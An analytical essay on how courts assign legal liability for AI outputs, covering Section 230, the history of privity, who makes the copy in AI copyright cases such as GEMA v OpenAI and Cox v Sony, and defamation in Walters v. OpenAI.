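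In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, based on the split reported in Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not the platform. The judge refused in June, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported in July that both companies had appealed. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court could still accept Meta's argument.

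A less conspicuous ruling the next month may matter more. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, although Wilkinson had called it a "federal immunity". So a company that fails to get a suit dismissed on this ground usually has to go through a trial before it can appeal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that 2,400 addiction suits can now proceed and that the court did not decide how far Section 230 reaches. Masnick and Beadon, who run the technology blog Techdirt and defend the broad reading, complain that the judges dismissed many of their own earlier rulings as loose wording or dicta.

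### Text that a model writes itself

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. If a model composes a false accusation that appears nowhere else, its developer seems at least partly responsible for creating it.

The US Supreme Court came near this question in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued Google because YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. At oral argument in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, and that Section 230 does not protect this. He then asked the lawyer to assume this was right and moved on to recommendations. A remark made during argument isn't even dictum. Three months later the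 court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230, because the family's claims seemed likely to fail anyway.

Trial judges have since begun to apply Section 230 to websites' use of generative AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal court in northern California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts. But in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a case about fraudulent advertisements, the same court held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if Meta's own AI tools had generated the text and images. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that other courts may never adopt the ruling. The two decisions are compatible because people wrote the posts in *Ryan*, while Meta's software allegedly wrote the advertisements in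 *Bouck*.

AI companies can argue for protection on the ground that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, yet people are still liable for the defamatory statements they assemble. The companies' argument looks stronger when a user has tricked a model into producing something illegal. Reason quotes Eric Goldman, another law professor, as suggesting that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". Even then, the developer could still count as a provider, because the words "in part" allow more than one.

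So the broad protection that *Zeran* gave websites probably doesn't extend to most text that a model composes, but no binding ruling settles the matter. The protection would help even less if a company's AI agent broke into a bank's computers, because the bank could sue over the break-in without treating the company as a publisher.

### From the mail coach to the Buick

Wright had a contract with Britain's Postmaster-General to keep mail coaches in safe repair. Winterbottom drove one for another contractor. The coach collapsed, and the fall left him lame for life. The judges assumed that his account was true but still ruled against him, because Wright had made his promise only to the Postmaster-General. Lord Abinger, who presided, feared that if Winterbottom could sue, so could every passenger and even a passer-by when a coach overturned, and he saw no limit to the absurd results. Another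 judge conceded that the ruling was hard on the driver but said that hard cases tend to make bad law.

Lawyers call the required contractual link "privity". *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that privity kept most claims over defective products within contract law in the nineteenth century. Buyers usually had a contract only with the shop, so almost no one hurt by a careless manufacturer's product could hold the manufacturer liable.

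New York's highest court made an exception after only ten years. A dealer in medicines had put the label of a harmless plant extract on a jar of poison, and a woman who never dealt with the dealer became seriously ill. The court let her sue because a mislabelled poison puts life in imminent danger. In later cases it had to decide what else was dangerous enough:

| Case | What failed | Could someone without a contract sue the maker? |
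|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) | Mislabelled poison | Yes |
| *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870) | Wheel of a circular saw | No |
| *Losee v. Clute* (1873) | Steam boiler | No |
| *Devlin v. Smith* (1882) | Painters' scaffold | Yes |
| *Torgesen v. Schultz* (1908) | Bottle of pressurised water | Yes |
| *Statler v. Ray* (1909) | Coffee urn | Yes |

By 1909 a coffee urn counted as dangerous, even though the decision on steam boilers had not been overruled. The exception had grown until its limits were unclear.

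Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, the car collapsed and MacPherson was hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not properly inspected it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority in 1916, concluded that the exception extended beyond poisons to any product reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made. If the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it, the maker owes them care whether or not they have a contract. Cardozo added that precedents from the age of the stage coach "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day". The chief judge dissented, relying on *Winterbottom*.

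Sharkey attributes this change to the car, because it exposed the public to danger on a new scale. That is surely part of the explanation, but the New York court had allowed four of these claims before the Buick case, and none involved a car. The rule also lasted longer elsewhere. The House of Lords made a similar change for Britain in 1932, and Massachusetts kept the rule until 1946.

### Why one rule outlasted the other

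The most obvious difference is that *Zeran* interprets a statute, while the privity rule was made by judges. American judges are slower to abandon their reading of a statute than a rule of their own, on the theory that the legislature can correct them. California's supreme court reasoned this way in 2006. But Congress rarely acts, and its main correction to Section 230, in 2018, dealt only with sex trafficking and prostitution. Courts and Congress can therefore each wait for the other to act. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state law, so a state court that preferred liability after notice had to argue that Congress had allowed it. Cardozo could rethink the privity rule without a legislature's permission. Even so, courts have recently narrowed *Zeran* without any change to the sentence that Wilkinson interpreted, so a statute can slow this kind of change but does not prevent it.

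The two rules differed in how much a dissenting court would disrupt. A website operates in every state at once, so a court that broke with *Zeran* would have changed the rules for companies everywhere. Similar increasing returns keep railway gauges uniform. New York, however, could change its law on boilers and coffee urns without much affecting Ohio, and other states could then see how the change had worked. The number of courts is a weaker explanation, because each rule came from one court with no authority over most of the courts that adopted it, and many others had the chance to reject it.

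Internet companies relied on *Zeran*. According to Masnick and Beadon, Section 230 was valuable mainly because it ended weak lawsuits early, before the legal bills grew. But manufacturers had relied on privity for decades and lost it anyway, so reliance alone can't explain why *Zeran* lasted. AI companies also have a weaker claim to reliance, because nobody has promised them that Section 230 covers what their models write. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that this protection is unclear and in some cases unlikely.

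The last factor is the severity of later harms. Severe injuries helped to bring down the privity rule, and two of the cases that narrowed *Zeran* involved the deaths of children. But severity made no difference in *Force* or *MySpace*, and a recent decision suggests that it can work against victims. In 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued several platforms for promoting extreme content and compulsive use, which they said had helped to radicalise him. A state appeals court dismissed the claims under Section 230 in 2025. On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court, which had also decided *MacPherson*, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

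For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, however, the majority relied on a lack of proximate cause rather than Section 230, finding the shooter's acts "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes the opinion as unsigned, six paragraphs long, limited to unusual facts and not designed to guide later courts. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who joined the majority but wrote separately, accepted that the plaintiffs had properly alleged an addictive design. She also doubted that Wilkinson's phrase about traditional editorial functions, which her court had endorsed in an earlier case, settles much about modern platforms. But she objected that liability on these facts would "sweep broadly", much as Lord Abinger had objected in 1842. The families therefore lost on causation rather than on the early precedent.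 If an AI agent caused harm without anyone directing it, there would be no murderer's act to break the causal chain.

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because several occur together. *Zeran* concerned a federal statute, a national industry and, at first, injuries to reputation, while *Winterbottom* differed on all three. Both cases are also famous partly because of how they turned out, so they don't represent early rulings in general, many of which later courts forgot. They do show that courts can widely adopt a ruling that doesn't bind them, and that judges can dismantle a rule of this kind by reinterpreting its exceptions. If legal form matters as much as it seems to, early rulings under the federal copyright statute are more likely to last than early rulings on negligence.

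The comparison is also uneven because *Winterbottom* had much longer to fail. When it was 29 years old, as *Zeran* is now, New York's courts had made only one exception to it, for poison, and had just refused to make another for a saw. An observer in 1871 would have said that *Winterbottom* had lasted. If judges took even half as long to discard a bad rule about AI as they took to discard privity, that rule could still be in force when the first catastrophe happens.

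## Copyright and who makes the copy

Music publishers are suing the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics. As part of its defence, Anthropic argued in April 2026 that whoever prompts its model Claude makes the copy and is the direct infringer, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright filings. Whether the judge agrees matters because US law holds a direct infringer liable without proof of intent or carelessness. If the user is the direct infringer, a copyright owner can succeed against the company only through secondary liability, part of which the US Supreme Court narrowed sharply in March 2026.

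### A bulletin board and a video recorder

American courts decide who made a copy by looking for volitional conduct, which means that a direct infringer's own conduct must have caused the copy. This requirement doesn't appear in the Copyright Act. Judge Ronald Whyte, of a federal trial court in California, introduced it in 1995 in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*. A critic of Scientology had posted the church's texts to an online discussion group, using a small bulletin board that connected to the internet through Netcom. Netcom's computers automatically copied the posts and kept them for 11 days.

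Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had held that loading a program into a computer's working memory makes a copy. Taken literally, that rule made every company whose machines passed along the critic's posts an infringer. Whyte held that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when somebody else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy. *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin, 2025) explains this requirement as a response to the harshness of the earlier rule. Whyte compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it, and rejected the direct infringement claim. But Netcom still had to defend the lawsuit, because Whyte allowed the church to pursue it for contributory infringement on the grounds that the church had complained and Netcom had done nothing.

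The ruling bound no other court, but a federal appeals court adopted it in 2004, and most of the others later accepted some version of it. Arguments about AI models now depend on a test that a trial judge devised for a bulletin board. This is good evidence that early rulings can spread by persuasion and last for decades, but weaker evidence of lock-in, because the test may have lasted because it is sensible. Judges created the requirement and can revise it, as New York's judges revised the privity rule.

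The best-known appeals decision is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision offered a video recorder kept in its own buildings instead of the customer's home. When a customer pressed "record", Cablevision's system stored the programme on a hard drive for that customer alone. The court held that the customer made the copy. It reasoned that a copy shop makes the copy when an employee decides to operate the machine at a customer's request, but the customer makes it when using a self-service photocopier that responds automatically. Another appeals court had already held a Michigan copy shop liable in 1996 for printing course readers, even though professors had chosen the contents.

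Cablevision chose which channels to carry. The judges accepted that this made it more involved in the copying than a copy shop owner, whose customers bring their own originals, but they still held that the customer made the copy. They left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else made it. An AI developer contributes far more to an output than Cablevision did to a recording.

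### Whether a model is more like the shop or the machine

Goranin tests both analogies against generative AI and proposes a jury instruction on the volition requirement. In Goranin's account, the requirement developed into a test of proximate causation. The federal appeals court for the western states took this view in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), explaining that "volition" here does not mean an act of will. That court's decisions bind the trial judges hearing the California lawsuits against Anthropic and the image company Midjourney.

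A chatbot is like a photocopier in that it responds to the user's request automatically, without an employee seeing it. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, though, because a photocopier's user brings the original. Someone who asks a chatbot for a song brings only the title, and the words come from the model.

The copy shop comparison fits that fact better. A customer who names a book and leaves the clerk to fetch it from the shop's own shelves has done about as much as the chatbot's user. But the court in *Cartoon Network* relied on the clerk's decision to run the machine, and no employee of an AI company makes that decision for each output. A court could treat the model as the clerk, but that would mean treating software as an employee, which the English taskforce avoids. It could instead look at earlier decisions by people at the company, such as what to train on and which outputs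 to block.

An on-demand video service may be a closer comparison than either. Its staff do nothing when a viewer presses play, but the service chose the catalogue. Justice Antonin Scalia used this example in a 2014 dissent to explain how the owner of an automated system can still act directly. A video service picks its films deliberately, though, while Anthropic's position, as PayAuthors summarises it, is that it collected the lyrics along with everything else when it gathered text from the web. A judge would have to decide whether choosing to copy much of the web counts as choosing each song on it.

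If the test is causation, the user's effort should also matter. *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) is OpenAI's filing in the lawsuits brought against it by the New York Times and other news publishers. It reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. It also says that experts for some of the publishers used over 250 million prompts to try to extract copies from the models, and got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. The argument that the user caused the copy is strong when the user sends thousands of trick prompts to extract an article, and much weaker when the user asks an ordinary question and gets protected text back.

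Goranin also considers how a developer's precautions might affect its liability. They seem to both help and hurt the developer. A user who defeats a filter has done more to cause the copy, but the filter is also evidence that the developer can control the model's output.

### Why *Cox* raises the stakes

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, music companies sued an internet provider because its subscribers were sharing songs illegally. A monitoring company had notified Cox of over 160,000 instances, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows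 Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider either actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to argue for keeping the older test of material contribution, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision* (2026).

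Suppose a chatbot reproduces a song and a judge rules that the user made the copy. Before *Cox*, the publisher could usually still win by proving that the company knew about such infringement and materially contributed to it. Now it must prove that the company intended infringement, which is hard when people mostly use the product for other things. The publisher can also claim vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change, but it must then prove that the company profited directly from the infringement and had the right and ability to stop it. If the judge ruled instead that the company made the copy, the publisher would not have to prove knowledge, intent, profit or control.

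Plaintiffs reacted quickly. The New York Times abandoned its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). It tried to bring one against Microsoft instead, for building the platform on which OpenAI trained its models, but in August the judge refused to allow it. The publishers suing Anthropic dropped both their contributory and vicarious claims in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). Because the dismissal was with prejudice, they cannot bring those claims again. For Claude's outputs, they now have to show that Anthropic itself made the copies.

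Both judges had been willing to hear secondary claims before *Cox*. In April 2025 the judge in the Times case found it plausible that ChatGPT's users were infringing, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). That October, the Californian judge let the claims against Anthropic go ahead in an *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). Secondary claims can still go ahead after *Cox*. The chip maker NVIDIA failed to get one dismissed because its toolkit for building models allegedly included scripts that fetched a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* stresses that the case centred on this specific function rather than the general toolkit.

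Although *Cox* concerned broadband subscribers, it may also affect how judges decide whether the user or the AI company made a copy. Before *Cox*, a judge who thought the company should pay could find that the user infringed and hold the company liable for helping. *Cox* mostly removed that option, so such a judge now has more reason to find that the company made the copy. Courts might then adopt a broader view of direct liability than they would have if *Cox* had come out the other way.

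### Nine German songs

A German court has already ruled on Anthropic's argument. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost in full in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich upheld most of GEMA's claims, as the law firm Taylor Wessing describes in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

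The court found two separate infringements. One was the copy of the lyrics inside the model. The judges held that the model contained the lyrics because it could reproduce them, whether one calls this storing the text or learning patterns from it. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, but Getty had not proved that the model memorised any of them. The Munich finding matters for attribution because the copy inside the model existed before anyone typed a prompt, so no user could have made it.

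The other infringement was in the outputs, and for this one OpenAI argued that users were responsible, because ChatGPT produces text only in response to a prompt and the user therefore creates the output. The court disagreed because OpenAI operated the models, had chosen the training data, including the lyrics, and was responsible for the models' architecture and for their memorising the songs. The models therefore had a significant influence on the outputs, and they generated the specific content. The court relied on what OpenAI had done, so it did not need to treat software as a person or an employee.

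German law can also treat the user as the one who makes a copy. In a 2009 case about an online video recorder, the Federal Court of Justice held that the customer makes the recording if the process is fully automatic, which is close to *Cartoon Network*. That ruling is consistent with *GEMA* if the source of the content matters, because a video recorder captures whatever the broadcaster transmits, while the lyrics came from OpenAI's own model. On that reading, *GEMA* would not apply when a user pastes a song into ChatGPT and asks for it back, and it may not apply when a user needs elaborate tricks to extract a song from the model.

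According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court also put the duty to prevent further infringements on the provider, even though it accepted that training data is hard to remove from a finished model. A user could hardly perform that duty, since only the company can retrain the model, filter its answers or buy a licence.

The ruling has little formal force for now because it is a first-instance decision about nine songs, and OpenAI appealed it in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending at the next higher court in Munich. The EU's Court of Justice may end up hearing the case. Its interpretation of EU copyright law binds courts in every member state, so its answer would matter far more than a regional court's. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that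 the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case on related questions that is already before the Court of Justice.

### Ultraman in two Chinese courts

Chinese courts have reached different conclusions in two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website that generated pictures of Ultraman when users asked for them. The operator had not trained the model and was paying another company for access to it, but the court held that the operator had itself reproduced and adapted the character. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and ordered the operator to stop ordinary prompts from producing Ultraman. It also criticised the operator for giving users no warning about infringement and rights holders no way to complain.

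The Hangzhou Internet Court decided the other case later that year. The platform in that case let users upload pictures, train small add-on models on them, and share the models. Some users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman. The court held that the users were the direct infringers and that the platform was liable for helping them, because it should have known about the infringement and had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The court ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan, and an appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024.

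The facts explain much of the difference. In Guangzhou the user supplied only a name and the system supplied the character, while in Hangzhou the users supplied the pictures. The same distinction separates *GEMA* from the video recorder case. Both companies lost, so in China the choice between direct and secondary liability mostly affected the courts' reasoning. An American court that applied secondary liability today, as the Hangzhou court did, would probably have to find the platform not liable unless vicarious liability applied, because "should have known" falls well short of the intent that *Cox* requires.

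### The American cases so far

No US court appears to have decided whether a user or an AI company makes the copy when a model reproduces a protected work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a Congressional Research Service report updated on 17 November 2026, surveys the case law and mentions no such ruling. Two lawsuits in California could produce one.

The film studios Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and their complaint calls its service a vending machine for unauthorised copies. They say that a subscriber can type a simple prompt that names no character and still get a famous one, as Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* explains. This example favours the studios more than a request for Darth Vader by name would, because the subscriber has not chosen what to copy. In Disney and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the studios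 accuse Midjourney of "blaming its subscribers for Midjourney's own conduct" and add that it would be liable for its subscribers' infringements anyway.

Since *Cox*, Midjourney has challenged that fallback. In July 2026 it moved for judgment, arguing that a service is not liable merely because some customers misuse it (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios replied that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious liability claim and that they had described the company's intent in detail (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). If Midjourney won this motion, the studios' case would depend more on who makes the copies, which the ruling would not settle.

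In the same case, Midjourney asked in June 2026 to see every prompt the studios had tried while preparing their complaints, and the judge let the studios withhold the ones they had not used. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, points out that this makes it harder to examine how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. If volition is a matter of causation, that difficulty is relevant to who made the copy as well as to fair use. However, the judge noted that subscribers had entered tens of millions of prompts associated with the studios' works. Those prompts should be much better evidence of ordinary use than the studios' own.

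Who typed the prompts is also an issue in the Anthropic case. The publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, in training and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic says the publishers' own agents prompted many of those outputs. If the person who prompts makes the copy, the publishers were copying songs they control, which is not infringement. If Anthropic makes the copy, the publishers' tests look more like an investigator's purchase of counterfeit goods, though Anthropic could still argue that the publishers had consented.

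At the first of two hearings in October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At the second, Lee called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the categories of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In a separate suit by music publishers over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in November but let the publishers try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). Anthropic had argued that the publishers gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the songs (PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026)).

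The better-known American rulings on AI and copyright do not help decide who makes a copy. In June 2025 two Californian judges held that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training models on them, though one held that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use. Fair use is a defence for someone who has copied, and nobody doubted that the companies had made the copies they trained on. Even a Supreme Court ruling that all training is fair use would not settle who makes the copy when a finished model outputs a song.

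However, a court that decides the user made the copy may also be more likely to excuse it as fair use, which depends partly on the purpose of the person doing the copying. A user who wants to sing along at home has a more sympathetic purpose than a company that sells subscriptions.

### Does a prompt make the user an author or an infringer?

US authorities have been reluctant to treat users as authors when a model produces the work. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said an AI program had created autonomously. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler's claim was not about prompts, but the US Copyright Office addressed them in a January 2025 report. The Office concluded that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide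 sufficient human control" to make the user the author, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. The Office compares the user to a client who gives an artist general directions. Courts don't have to accept this view, and an artist is challenging it in *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

Someone who did too little to be the author of a work can still infringe copyright, because infringement requires only causing a copy, not the creative contribution that authorship requires. For example, a student who photocopies a novel has copied it despite writing none of it.

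A prompt can also give the user more control over copying than over creating. When a user asks for a picture of a harbour at dusk, the model determines nearly everything about how it looks. A request for the complete lyrics of a particular song leaves the model almost no choice, because any departure from the original would be a mistake. The user has determined what the output should be, even without knowing a single line of the song. The Copyright Office's reasoning therefore doesn't help a user who requests a specific work.

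The argument that users are not the authors of an AI system's output is more useful to a user who never named the copied work. Someone who types "masked villain in space" and gets Darth Vader chose neither the character nor the details of the picture. If this person is not the author because the system determined the expression, there is also reason to doubt that they caused the copying. Comparing the user to a client who hires an artist would help the studios too if a court extended the comparison to infringement. When a client commissions a picture of a famous character, the artist makes the copy, and the client is usually liable only for asking.

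Courts in China have already treated authorship and liability as separate questions. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of a picture made with the image model Stable Diffusion, because the user had chosen and repeatedly adjusted the prompts and settings. Less than three months later, the Guangzhou court held an operator responsible for the Ultraman pictures. The two rulings came from different courts on different facts, but they do not contradict each other.

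Courts also have a practical reason to keep authorship and infringement apart. They can accept a picture with no author much more easily than an infringing copy with no infringer. Anyone may use a picture that has no author, and nobody has lost anything they owned. But the owner of an infringed work has suffered a loss, and with no infringer, can't recover it from anyone.

### What other fields could borrow

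Judges in other fields could take either of two rules from these disputes. One, which resembles *Cartoon Network*, is that the actor is whoever gave the last specific instruction. The other, which resembles *GEMA*, is that the actor is whoever built and runs the system. They give different answers even within copyright:

| What happens | Whoever gave the last specific instruction | Whoever built and runs the system |
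|---|---|---|
| A user asks for the lyrics of a named song | User | Company |
| A user describes a vague villain and gets a famous one | No clear answer | Company |
| A user pastes in a song and asks for it back | User | Company, though it supplied none of the words |
| A user asks a website that pays for access to another firm's model | User | The website, the developer or both |

The last-instruction rule works only when somebody specified the thing that went wrong, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts without a user. The builder-and-operator rule does cover such an agent, but it is easiest to apply when one company both builds and operates the system, as OpenAI did in the Munich case. The Guangzhou court blamed the service's operator, which had not trained the model. A court that cared most about the choice of training data would have blamed the developer instead.

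Neither rule has an obvious place in negligence cases, which often don't depend on who performed the final act. The most likely connection is causation. If the western appeals court held that users are the proximate cause of the copies they request, a developer facing an injury claim could quote the ruling, because tort judges routinely use the same term.

But courts use "proximate cause" for different purposes in copyright and negligence. In copyright, it helps to separate the person who copied from those who merely helped. In negligence, an injury can have several proximate causes, so a careless developer doesn't escape liability just because a user was also at fault. A judge who noticed this difference would have good reason to distinguish the copyright ruling in an ordinary injury case, and even better reason in a case about mass deaths.

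## Defamation and Walters v. OpenAI

A defamation plaintiff must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement, and "published" here means communicated to at least one other person. If a model wrote the statement, the publisher might be the company, the user or nobody. Courts face much the same problem in copyright, where they must decide who made the copy. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court became the first American court to give full reasons in an AI defamation case. It ruled for OpenAI without having to decide who had published the statement.

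### An invented embezzlement

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand, was looking into a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes what happened next. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. Riehl tried the link twice more and eventually got a made-up summary, in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

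Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl was unusually likely to notice the mistake, since he sat on the foundation's board and had seen ChatGPT make things up before. When he asked it for news reports about the case, its reply gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, well before the complaint. Within 90 minutes he had confirmed that the accusation was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

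### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) explains that Cason gave three reasons, each enough on its own for OpenAI to win.

The first reason was that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have believed ChatGPT's accusation without checking it. American libel law covers only statements that a reasonable reader would take as fact. AEI gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over a magazine parody that depicted him preaching drunk, because the jury thought nobody would take it literally. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings about errors, and ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link. Cason also found that Riehl himself had not believed the accusation.

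A warning about errors is weaker than a parody, however, because it tells readers only that a claim might be false, not that it is. The specific signs of trouble in Riehl's conversation make Cason's conclusion easier to defend than a rule that general warnings are always enough. The decision comes closest to blaming Riehl where, as the communications lawyer Dori notes, it cites expert testimony that his prompting and his choice to ignore the warnings had contributed to the false output.

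The second reason was that Walters could not show fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason held that Walters was a public figure and had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false.

Cason also held that Walters could not prove negligence, the lower standard that applies to private people. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning at length. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher with the normal skill of its profession would have done in OpenAI's position, and he offered no evidence of this. He argued instead that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make things up. Cason replied that this standard would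 amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could satisfy it. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters called no expert to dispute this.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. The law presumes that some accusations cause harm, but his admission rebutted that presumption. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

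### Whether OpenAI was the publisher

None of this required Cason to decide who had published the accusation. OpenAI had raised that issue earlier in its motion to dismiss, arguing in part that ChatGPT's output was not a publication. The argument has some logic, because defamation requires that someone other than the author receive the statement, and if Riehl was the author of the text he had requested, no one else had read it. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* rejected the motion in January 2024 but gave no reasons, so later courts cannot draw on it for an argument about who publishes a model's output.

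Cason's later ruling refers to "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" when describing the standard of care that Walters failed to prove OpenAI had breached. A future plaintiff may quote the phrase, but Cason could assume that OpenAI was the publisher because it won either way. Looking back on the case a year later, the media law blog Inforrm still lists the identity of the publisher, if there is one, among the hardest open questions.

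### A false statement that nobody meant

Nobody at OpenAI meant to accuse Walters of anything, but lack of intent did not protect a publisher under the old common law. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had printed a humorous story about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones, a character it said it had invented. A real barrister had the same name, and the House of Lords upheld his damages even though he accepted that the writer had not meant him. American constitutional law now requires some fault, so a plaintiff has to identify a person or company that knew the statement was false or was careless about whether it was true.

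The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed two ways to do this in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). Both focus on the company's conduct, so a court need not decide whether a model can know or intend anything. The first relies on notice. If someone tells a company that its model keeps making a particular false accusation, and the company does nothing to block it, people at the company now know that the statement is false. That could satisfy even the actual malice standard. The second relies on careless design, and private people could use it if they can prove a loss. They could argue, for example, that a careful company would have made its software check quotations against real sources before displaying them. Neither argument requires a human to have written, read or approved the statement. Both would matter less if Section 230 protected what models write, but it probably doesn't.

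Volokh doubts that a general warning should protect the company, because a newspaper that prints a damaging rumour can be liable even if it labels the story a rumour. Walters made a similar argument, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who starts every story by saying it might not be true (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*).

The opposing argument is that a statement damages a reputation only if somebody might believe it, and a warned user has good reason not to. AEI adds that Cason's approach encourages companies to be open about errors and journalists to check what they are told. But Eric Goldman's blog points out that if warnings are enough on their own to defeat a claim, there is no point in suing over what chatbots say. Inforrm expects warnings to carry less weight as people come to trust AI. A reader has little reason to doubt any single answer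 from a model that is nearly always right. A more accurate model could therefore expose its developer to a greater risk of liability for each false statement, even though it makes fewer of them.

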